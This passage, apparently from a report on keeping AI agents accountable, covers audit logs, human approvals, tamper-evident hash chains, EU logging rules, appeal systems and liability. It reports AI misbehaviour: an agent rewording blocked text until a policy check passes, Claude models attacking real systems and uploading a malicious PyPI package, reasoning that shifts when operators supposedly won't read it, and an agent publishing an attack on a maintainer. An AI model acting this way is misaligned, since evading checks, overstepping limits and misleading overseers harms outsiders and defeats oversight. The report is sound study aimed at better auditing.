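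| Coverage of the whole run | Retries, refusals and handovers, as well as the final step | It omits an earlier draft that a policy check blocked |
| Decidable compliance | Every fact on which the company's rules depend | It has no field for approvals |
| Traceable responsibility | The chain from the action back to whoever started it | It names the agent that sent the email, but not the one that assigned the task |
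| Intact evidence | Proof that nobody has altered the entries | Anyone with access to the database can edit an entry without leaving a trace |

Omitting retries from a log can change a reviewer's verdict. If a policy check blocked an agent's first draft of an email and the agent then reworded it until it passed, the final email may be an evasion of the policy. It looks like routine work if the log contains only the final version.

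The condition on compliance, which the shop's log failed when it had no field for approvals, has a simple proof. If a rule depends on a fact that none of the relevant entries record, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many other entries there are. Nian and colleagues admit that this is "not a deep result", but it has large practical consequences.

Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every email to an outside address before it is sent. To check whether an email followed the rule, a reviewer needs the recipient, the time of sending, and the time and content of any approval. If the log records the recipient, the time of sending and the full text, but not approvals, then an email that a manager approved at 10:02 and that was sent at 10:03 leaves the same record as one sent at 10:03 without approval. The reviewer can't tell which happened.

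If the software fills in an approver's name whenever someone approves an email, a blank field is evidence that nobody did, but if the log never had that field, the missing name isn't evidence either way. The company therefore has to write its rules before it designs the log, because nobody can add the field for emails that have already gone out.

The proof covers only rules that software can check mechanically. It does not cover a rule like "Disclose nothing confidential," because two reviewers may disagree about whether an email broke it even after reading the whole email.

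Evidence on how many agents keep inadequate logs is indirect. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. These weaknesses are not logging faults, but a system that accepts unchecked input is unlikely to produce reliable records.

Investigators can sometimes recover part of a missing record. One method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote each passage. When researchers removed all the agents' names from the text, the method still attributed 21.5% to 24.5% of it to the right agent, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. This still leaves most of the text unattributed, and the method can't show whether anyone approved an action.

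### Approvals that only the operator records

Adding an approval field to the record doesn't determine who fills it in. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows a firm that states that "a person approves every external email". The paper first turns this statement into a claim an auditor can test. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must be covered by a permission that names the recipient and the file, and a signed-in person must have approved that permission before the email went out.

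The auditor gets records from three sources: the agent's own log, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. Zhao and colleagues made up these records for teaching.

| Email | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First | The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient at 10:02:15 | Complied |
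| Second | The agent's log has a confirmation click in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission | Violated the rule |
| Third | The agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry, and a person may have used the same account | Undecidable |

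Someone apparently did click "confirm" for the second email, but only the agent's own software recorded the click, and the click created no permission on the server. The case follows a draft internet standard for agents' identities, which also states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

Zhao and colleagues derive from this the general result that no reliable method can confirm that people approved an agent's actions if only the audited party records the approvals. The proof again compares two histories. In one, a person approved every email, while in the other, nobody approved one of the emails but the firm's software recorded an approval anyway. The independent records are the same in both, so a method that confirms the claim in the first history would wrongly confirm it in the second.

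Disproving a claim is easier than confirming it. The second email alone shows that the firm's statement is false, while confirming the statement requires matching every delivery in March to a permission. The result also depends on assumptions, chiefly that the independent records are accurate and that the firm can't alter them. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested their method on a real company.

This is a problem for approval per action as well as for review afterwards. A company that says a person approves everything its agent does may have no evidence of this except entries made by its own software. The online shop has a fairly simple remedy. Employees can approve refunds on the payment provider's website instead of in the agent's chat window, and the shop can compare the agent's log with the provider's statement every day. The comparison would reveal refunds missing from the log, as well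 as logged refunds that may never have happened.

Even a perfect record of approval doesn't show what the approver understood. The testers who let through six dangerous commands out of seven would all have left valid approvals in a log.

### How a log can expose tampering

The simplest protection is an append-only log, in which software can add entries but not change or delete them. This stops an agent from altering the record of its earlier actions, but an administrator with access to the underlying file can still edit it directly.

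A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes when the data change. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint is calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. A toy version for the shop's refunds could use this formula:

*fingerprint = last two digits of (amount + 3 × previous fingerprint)*

The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous fingerprint counts as 0.

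| Entry | Refund | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if the second refund becomes $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | $450 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | $20 | 10 | 95 |

For the second entry, 450 + 3 × 60 is 630, which gives a fingerprint of 30. Suppose an employee later changes the $450 to $45 to hide an overpayment. A reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 25, but the log contains 30. If the employee also replaces the 30 with 25, the third fingerprint will be wrong, because it should now be 95.

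The employee can get round this by recalculating every later fingerprint, which makes the log consistent again. The forgery can then be detected only if someone outside the employee's reach kept a copy of the old final fingerprint, 10. That one number is enough to detect a change to any of the three entries. Without it, the employee could also delete the third entry unnoticed, since the first two would still be consistent.

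The toy formula is easy to cheat. Changing $450 to $150 gives 330, which also ends in 30, so the reviewer wouldn't notice the change. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

A digital signature adds proof of who wrote the entries. The log's writer uses a secret key to sign each fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the secret key can recalculate the chain but can't sign it. However, if the company holds the key, the signature doesn't protect against tampering by the company.

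Checking a long chain can mean reading all of it. Zhang's program avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs and repeating this with the results until one is left. An outsider can then verify any one of 10,000 entries from about 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes, without seeing the others. Like a simple chain, this method still needs a copy of the final fingerprint stored somewhere else.

All these methods prove that nobody has changed an entry since an outsider received the fingerprint, but not that the entry was true. If the agent logs a refund of $45 while $450 leaves the account, the chain preserves the wrong number. The methods also don't prove that the log is complete, because an action that nobody recorded has no fingerprint.

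Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers tampered with the log that an agent's surrounding software kept about itself, leaving out real events or adding false ones in 28 cases. A hash chain over that log detected none of the changes, while a second log kept outside the software exposed all 28. A company that advertises "tamper-proof logs" should therefore have to say which independent record it compares them with.

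### Who holds the record and who may read it

An accurate, unaltered record can still mislead if its owner decides how much of it other people see. The robotaxi company Cruise is a well-documented example.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. The car's cameras recorded all of this.

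The next day, Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed its cars. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage the officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, which Bloomberg News identifies as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The DMV received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permit on October 24, partly for misrepresenting safety information.

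Cruise disputed this, and a spokeswoman told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown officials the complete video several times. But the California Highway Patrol, whose staff had also attended, backed the DMV's account. Cruise then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors. In the findings that Cruise published, the firm concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but that internet problems had probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings didn't mention it because they had planned to let the "video speak for itself". The law firm, which Cruise was paying, found no proof that anyone intended to deceive the regulators.

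The written record was worse because it was incomplete. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a report that Cruise sent to NHTSA the day after the crash. Cruise left out the dragging, although the form required a description of events after the crash. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, even in a later version ten days after the accident. Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

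A hash chain would have made no difference here, because nobody altered the video. The regulators needed their own copy of the file quickly. NHTSA had one within a day, which is probably how the omission came to light. A company that shows a recording over a video call can leave something out deliberately, by accident or because of a bad connection, and the viewer can't easily tell which.

The car's software also misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. An investigator with only a log of the software's decisions would have seen that the car had responded to a side impact, but the camera footage showed a person underneath it.

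The companies that run AI agents usually hold the logs themselves, as Cruise did. In aviation, by contrast, crash investigators take the flight recorder away and read it, and in securities trading, brokers must send their order records to a central database every day. An operator of AI agents could similarly give an auditor a standing right to read the log. Bengio and colleagues also describe a recommendation from OpenAI to give users a ledger of what an agent did for them, which they can check without having to approve each step.

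### When the log includes the agent's reasoning

AI models often write out their reasoning before they act, and many logs keep this text. Bengio and colleagues recommend recording it, including plans that the agent rejected. The text appears to show why the agent acted as it did, which a list of actions can't show.

Anthropic relied on the models' reasoning in its first account of the Claude incidents, in July 2026. In that reasoning, the models regularly called the internet a simulation. The company concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models.

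In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude "said it believed". It now believes the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about the harm. Anthropic changed its view because of several tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package to PyPI.

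In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model had received from outside systems during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It classified 72% of the responses as simulated and didn't address the question for the rest. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

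In another test, Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package, and added evidence that the systems were real. The model's reasoning then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it continued acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting this way because it believed everything was simulated, it should have stopped in more runs.

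The belief did have some effect. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The model's answers also varied with the audience. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether the model's actions were having real effects, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases. That rose to 27% when the question included a promise that operators wouldn't read the answer. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning. This makes the reviewer's job harder, because reasoning can be misleading without any sign of intent.

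A reviewer should therefore treat written reasoning like a statement from a witness who has a stake in the outcome. They can use it to decide where to look and should take a plain admission of harm seriously, but they should look for support elsewhere in the log before accepting a reassuring explanation. The reviewer should judge whether an agent broke a rule by its tool calls and their results. Mythos 5, for example, published the package regardless of how its reasoning described the internet.

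Some rules, such as the ban on spoofing, depend on intent. Regulators infer a trader's intention mainly from repeated conduct, and Anthropic in effect did the same by running the model again under different conditions. Rerunning the model this way requires the same version of the model and all the input it had at each step, in addition to a transcript. During this incident, software twice condensed the model's earlier work to save space, and the model's answers about real-world harm shifted noticeably after the second time. A log without the condensed versions would have left out a possible cause of that shift.

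Outsiders usually can't run such tests, because only the developer has the model. METR's investigation partly addresses this, but the company wrote the September account itself and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up questions more than its newer methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

### What EU law requires

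The AI Act's logging duties, like its rules on human oversight, cover only high-risk systems. The main rule, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, follow a system's performance after its sale, and monitor it in use.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. That last item makes it possible to check whether two people confirmed each match, as required.

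Two other articles set out who must keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

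Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so a company that deleted its records after the minimum period could have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for a suitable period, which should lead careful companies to keep hiring logs longer, since unfair patterns can take years to appear. But companies make the first judgement about how long is suitable.

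None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the law that postponed them and the human oversight rules took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Both sets of rules now begin to apply on December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that a grace period covers some systems already on the market.

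Zhao and colleagues object that Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't say which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. The article also doesn't explicitly require hash chains, signatures or an independent second log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what.

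Technical standards should fill in some of this detail, but they are also late. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two of them fit together. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes what logging systems should be able to do and how to structure the information. prEN 18229-1, a European standard, connects that work to the Act, so companies that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. At the end of September 2026, the international standard was a final draft and the European one was still awaiting approval. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international standard, which would leave companies less than six months before the first deadline.

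The draft internet standard on agents' identities is stricter in one respect, since it requires audit records that expose tampering. But its minimum list of fields includes the requested action and doesn't require details such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum and still not show where an email went.

### The privacy cost of complete records

Nearly every detail that makes a log more useful to a reviewer also makes a leak more harmful. A full record of the disputed email would contain the search of the customer database, the customers' details, the message, the attachment and the approver's name. In its guidance on securing agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, Google warns that logs become a target for attackers and need their own protection. American regulators removed investors' names from the trading audit trail partly for this reason.

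The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, while EU data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats this minimum as a legal baseline for keeping the data. A company that wants to keep logs for three years needs a better reason than that they might be useful.

Companies can record less and still keep some evidence. The mail gateway in Zhao and colleagues' example stores a fingerprint of each attachment instead of the file. If the file still exists elsewhere, an auditor can prove that the agent sent exactly that version to that recipient, but without the file nobody can tell whether it contained anything confidential. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting the independent second log to the fields that the rule requires, and restricting who may read it and for how long.

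Deletion also conflicts with hash chains, because removing an old entry breaks the chain just as tampering would. The usual solution is to store personal data separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The company can then delete the data and the chain will still verify. But someone could work out a deleted address by calculating the fingerprint of every address in a town and looking for a match. To prevent this, the software has to mix a secret random number into each fingerprint and delete that number along with the data.

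People who never dealt with the company have the least control over what it keeps about them. If the shop's agent emails a stranger's home address to a customer, a complete log holds another copy of that address. The stranger probably doesn't know the log exists, so they have no reason to ask the shop to delete the address.

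## Whether harm to third parties can be undone, and who answers for it

If a shop's AI agent gives away a stranger's address in an email, the stranger can't object without knowing about the email. An employee who later finds it in the log can correct the agent, but that alone doesn't help the stranger. Reviewing actions afterwards protects outsiders only if they learn what happened, can contest it, and can get back what they lost.

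### Trades that exchanges cancel

Stock exchanges have rules that let them cancel, or "break", a trade made at a clearly erroneous price, so that the seller keeps the shares and the buyer keeps the money. Under the rule in force in early 2010, as the SEC described it, FINRA broke trades in exchange-listed shares only if the price differed from a reference price, usually the last sale, by at least a set amount.

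After the crash of May 6, 2010, exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. All were priced at least 60% away from the reference price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. If a share had last sold for $100, an investor who sold at $39 during the crash got the share back, while one who sold at $41 lost $59. The SEC complained that the process had not been transparent to the market.

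Cancelling a trade can also hurt someone who did nothing wrong. If a trader bought a share at $39 and resold it at $90 in the rebound, cancelling only the purchase would leave them owing a share that they might have to buy for $100. Traders who can't tell which trades will stand have a reason to stop trading in a crisis. Rule changes later in 2010 therefore removed the exchanges' discretion over the threshold in many situations. These include events in which five or more securities have suspect trades within five minutes, according to a Federal Register notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010).

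When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in 2012, the disruption involved about 148 stocks, but the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six, according to IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*. The Daily Maverick reports that a trade had to be at least 30% away from the opening price to qualify for cancellation. Most of Knight's trades were closer to normal prices, so they stood. Knight had to sell the stock it had bought by mistake. The next day it put its loss at about $440 million in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, *Knight Capital Group Provides Update Regarding August 1st Disruption To Routing* (2012).

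This was fair to outsiders. People who sold shares to Knight couldn't have known that its software was faulty, and cancelling the trades would have made them pay for its mistake. CMS's *SEC* (2012) quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as saying that clear rules had given the market certainty about which trades the exchanges could break. The 2010 crash was harsher because many of the people left with losses had not caused it.

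Even this limited power to reverse trades depends on unusual conditions. An exchange records every trade and can contact both sides, and investors can see within minutes what price they got. At the time, shares and money changed hands three business days after a trade, so an exchange could cancel the trade before either had moved. When an AI agent sends an email or an instant payment, there is no such delay in which to cancel it.

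### Content decisions that users can appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people contest decisions that online platforms make in enormous numbers, often by software. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must tell the user why, whether it used automated tools, and how to appeal. It must also send the reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, which can't use software alone to decide the complaint. They can also take the dispute to an independent body or a court. The smallest companies are exempt from most of this.

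Users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions to the platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That is far more than courts could have corrected.

The 30% covers only decisions that someone appealed, so it is not an error rate. In the invented figures below, two platforms have the same reversal rate although one makes ten times as many mistakes. The example assumes that both platforms decide every appeal correctly.

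| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts removed wrongly | 50 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 30 | 30 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 70 | 70 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong removals left uncorrected | 20 | 470 |

A platform may also reverse a decision because the user supplied new information, or because a second reviewer took a different view of a borderline post. It can lower its reversal rate by making better decisions or by rejecting more appeals. To find the error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed.

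The independent bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who take a dispute that far are even less typical of all users, and the bodies can't force a platform to comply. Still, a platform that often loses these disputes has probably not been judging its own decisions strictly enough. According to the Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in that half-year were based on the platforms' own terms rather than on reports of illegal content, so in most internal appeals the company is interpreting rules it wrote.

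The DSA works best for people whose posts are removed. Someone harmed by a post that stays up gets no notice and has to find and report it. They have some recourse afterwards, since Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content that platforms left up, as well as about removed posts and suspended accounts (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

A platform can easily restore a post if it has kept a copy. Making up for the lost time is harder, for example if a restaurant's account was suspended during its busiest month.

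Researchers can now compare platforms more easily. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* says the platforms' reports follow a common template, with categories that match those in the public database.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency also kept records that let it correct its decisions, but it acted on them far too late. In October 2013, the agency launched MiDAS, a system that searched for fraudulent benefit claims. When the software flagged someone, it sent them a questionnaire. It recorded a finding of fraud if the person didn't reply or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw).

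Many people never saw the questionnaire. The system searched six years of old claims and put the questionnaire in each person's online account with the agency, which many had stopped using long before. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the questionnaire also didn't explain why the software suspected fraud. The finding became final if nobody protested within 30 days. The agency could then take the money from wages and tax refunds, along with a penalty of four times the amount, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. Someone overpaid $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000 before interest.

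Teddy Broe's case, described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), shows how the process failed. The agency made a finding against Broe in July 2014 and demanded more than $8,000. Broe no longer used the online account and didn't protest until April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as too late. It reversed the finding in November, almost 16 months after making it, and later returned the money.

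Grant Bauserman did learn of the accusation in time. The agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested before the deadline. It took his tax refund the following June without having resolved the protest. In September, three weeks after he sued, it declared its findings void, and it later repaid him. His right to contest the decision was of little use because protesting didn't stop the agency from collecting.

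Michigan's unemployment agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases of 49,910 people. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state's own announcement, gives the results for findings that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
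| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases had overturned 93%. The state said most of the people it cleared had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. They shouldn't have been charged the fraud penalty, so they owed less than the agency had demanded.

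The lower reversal rate for cases that an investigator saw suggests that human involvement helped, although the software may have sent investigators different kinds of cases. Even so, the agency later rejected more than two in five of the findings in those cases.

The Michigan figures also show that many wrong findings can go unappealed. The state auditor found that fraud findings survived in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of the computer's findings against people who hadn't appealed. Many of them probably didn't appeal because they never saw the notice.

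Repayment was slow. By December 2016, more than a year after the automatic decisions stopped, the state had refunded $5.4 million to 2,571 people. In August 2017, it was still returning a total of $20.8 million. Michigan did not agree to compensation beyond refunds until October 2022, when it settled for $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, after almost nine years of litigation. About 3,200 people were to share the money, and their lawyer told Bridge Michigan that each would receive more than they had lost. In July 2024, the court was still waiting for signed forms from 377 possible recipients, according to the State of Michigan's *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024).

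The settlement excluded many victims because it covered only people who first had money taken on or after March 9, 2015, six months before Bauserman sued (State of Michigan, 2022). Someone who lost a tax refund a week before the cutoff got nothing from it, even if the accusation was just as wrong.

Refunds also couldn't undo the harm people had suffered before they were repaid. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the victims, told Michigan Public (2017) that some people had lost their homes or pleaded guilty to crimes they hadn't committed. Prosecutors dropped charges against 186 people in July 2017, according to WKAR (2017), nearly two years after the agency stopped letting the software decide such cases.

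### Leaked data and damaged reputations

Some harms can't be undone. The company whose database Claude broke into in 2026 could change its passwords once it learned of the break-in, but it couldn't make the exposed data secret again.

Reputations are also hard to restore. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to the code of matplotlib, a popular piece of software that programmers use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) recounts the incident in a link post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

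It is not certain that the agent acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* noted at the time that a person might have written the post or been posing as an AI. The agent's GitHub activity is some evidence that it did act alone, since it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. In the follow-up posts to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

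The operator came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The operator said they hadn't asked for the attack or read it before publication, and that they usually answered the agent's questions about comments with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised, though Shambaugh called the apology half-hearted.

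The operator had told the agent to blog often about what it was doing, which made its work easy to review. But the blog was public, so everyone else could read the attack as soon as the operator could. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online. Then the news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotes to Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, but Shambaugh now had two false accounts to correct.

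Shambaugh coped better than most people would. The agent had posted its link where Shambaugh would see it, and Shambaugh already understood how such agents work and could spend hours on a rebuttal the same day. Shambaugh said, "The next thousand people won't be ready." A job applicant might never find out that an employer had read something similar about them, and so could not answer it.

Nobody could establish who ran the agent, and the operator remained anonymous even after choosing to speak. The operator had also switched between AI models from several companies, so none of those companies had a complete record. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners and owners liable for what their agents do.

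### Delaying the effect so that review comes first

An operator can protect outsiders by delaying an action's effect, as the stock market did with its three days. The agent finishes its work, but the result takes effect only after a holding period, and only if nobody objects during it. An action that needs approval, by contrast, doesn't go ahead until someone says yes.

If the online shop had held its refunds until noon, the employee reading the log at nine could have cancelled all forty overnight mistakes before the shop sent any money. But every customer with a correct refund would have waited too. If the shop makes 100 mistakes among 10,100 refunds a month, holding every refund delays 100 correct ones for each mistake. The shop could delay fewer customers by holding only large refunds or those to an account it hasn't paid before.

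The holding period has to be longer than the review delay. A five-minute hold does nothing if nobody reviews the action until morning. A hold also helps outsiders only if they get the notice or somebody looks after their interests. Michigan waited 30 days before a finding became final, and sometimes took months or years longer to collect, but the wait did not help people whose notices went to accounts they no longer opened.

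A later case against the same agency led to a stronger safeguard. During the pandemic, the agency asked people to repay benefits before it had decided their appeals. The State of Michigan's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025) says this affected more than 23,000 people. Under the $55 million settlement, the agency may not collect until a person has used up their rights to review and appeal, according to MIRS News' *Preliminary OK given to 55M settlement in UIA collection case*. That rule would have protected Bauserman, whose protest was pending when the agency took his tax refund, but Broe would also have needed a letter in the post.

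Staged release limits how many people an error can reach. The faulty update in the earlier example led to 72,000 wrong actions in a day. If the company had given the update only 1% of the work on the first day, it would have led to 720. One of those might still have leaked a stranger's address, so staged release suits harms that the company can repair or compensate for. It also delays the benefits of a good update, which matters if the update fixes a security flaw.

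With escrow, a neutral party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. If an AI shopping agent orders the wrong machine from a small manufacturer, the buyer can recover the payment as long as it is in escrow. The manufacturer bears part of the cost, since it has to pay for parts and wages while it waits for its money. Escrow also doesn't help when an agent sends a harmful message, because the damage happens when someone reads it.

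Holding periods can work well for publishing. If the Python registry PyPI had kept new packages private for a day while it scanned them, it could have removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package before anyone downloaded it. But urgent fixes to other software would also have waited a day, leaving users exposed to known flaws.

Some actions are useless if they come too late. An agent that freezes stolen bank cards has to act before the thief spends the money, and one that disconnects a failing power line may have only seconds. But a mistaken freeze can leave someone unable to pay for a hotel room late at night. The operator can make such actions temporary, for example by freezing the card for an hour while a person decides whether to extend the freeze. The customer also needs a quick way to object, and a bank that saves money by blocking fraud can afford to staff a phone line for this.

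### Who is liable now

An AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so a victim has to bring a claim against a person or company, which may be the operator, the developer of the model, or the maker of the software that runs it. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law on harm caused by AI agents, so victims mostly rely on older rules.

If the shop broke EU data protection law by emailing the stranger's address to a customer, it would owe the stranger compensation for any actual damage, which can include distress. The AI Act is less useful to individual victims because its fines go to public authorities.

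An EU directive on product liability, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as logs, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The directive covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It applies to death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not to a leak, a damaged reputation or a financial loss on its own. Companies can't claim under it. It also excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business, which may include some of the software that people use to run agents at home.

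For most other harms in the EU, the victim has to show under national law that someone was at fault. In 2022, the Commission proposed a directive to make this easier in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. It is therefore still harder in some countries than in others to prove that an operator supervised an agent badly.

In the United States, liability rules come mainly from state law. An operator who fails to take reasonable care may have to pay for the resulting harm, but courts have had few chances to decide what reasonable care means for an agent that works unsupervised. A California law that took effect in January 2026 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. American courts often refuse compensation for negligence that causes only financial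 loss, and they have not settled when software counts as a product.

Liability for defamation is even less certain. Under US law, a private person generally has to show at least that the publisher was careless about the truth, and a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It is unclear how courts should apply these standards to an operator who never read the post. Giving such operators a defence would reward them for not looking. The victim may also have to go to court just to learn the operator's name, and federal law generally protects websites from liability for other people's posts. If nobody can identify the operator, one of Shavell's conditions for liability to encourage care is not met.

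Governments have their own protections against lawsuits. Michigan argued that people harmed by its fraud-detection system couldn't sue it for damages under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument four to three in July 2022, and held that the state can be liable for its agents' actions whether or not they followed official policy. Those agents were human officials, so the ruling doesn't settle how the law treats software that acts on its own. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create a right to such damages, while the third would have kept an older test and denied damages in this case. The state settled three months later, before a trial on whether it had violated anyone's rights.

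In the 2023 ruling reproduced by FindLaw, however, a federal appeals court held that two individual supervisors were immune. The four people still suing had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was not enough. The court did not decide whether the notices met constitutional standards. A victim in another state might therefore have nobody to sue if both the state and its officials are immune.

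When several companies are involved, it is also unclear how they should split the cost of compensation. The 2026 Claude incidents, for example, followed a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the test environment. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement is about preventing a repeat, not about who would compensate the organisations that Claude broke into. Those organisations could try to sue either company, but most of the evidence about what went wrong belongs to the two companies.
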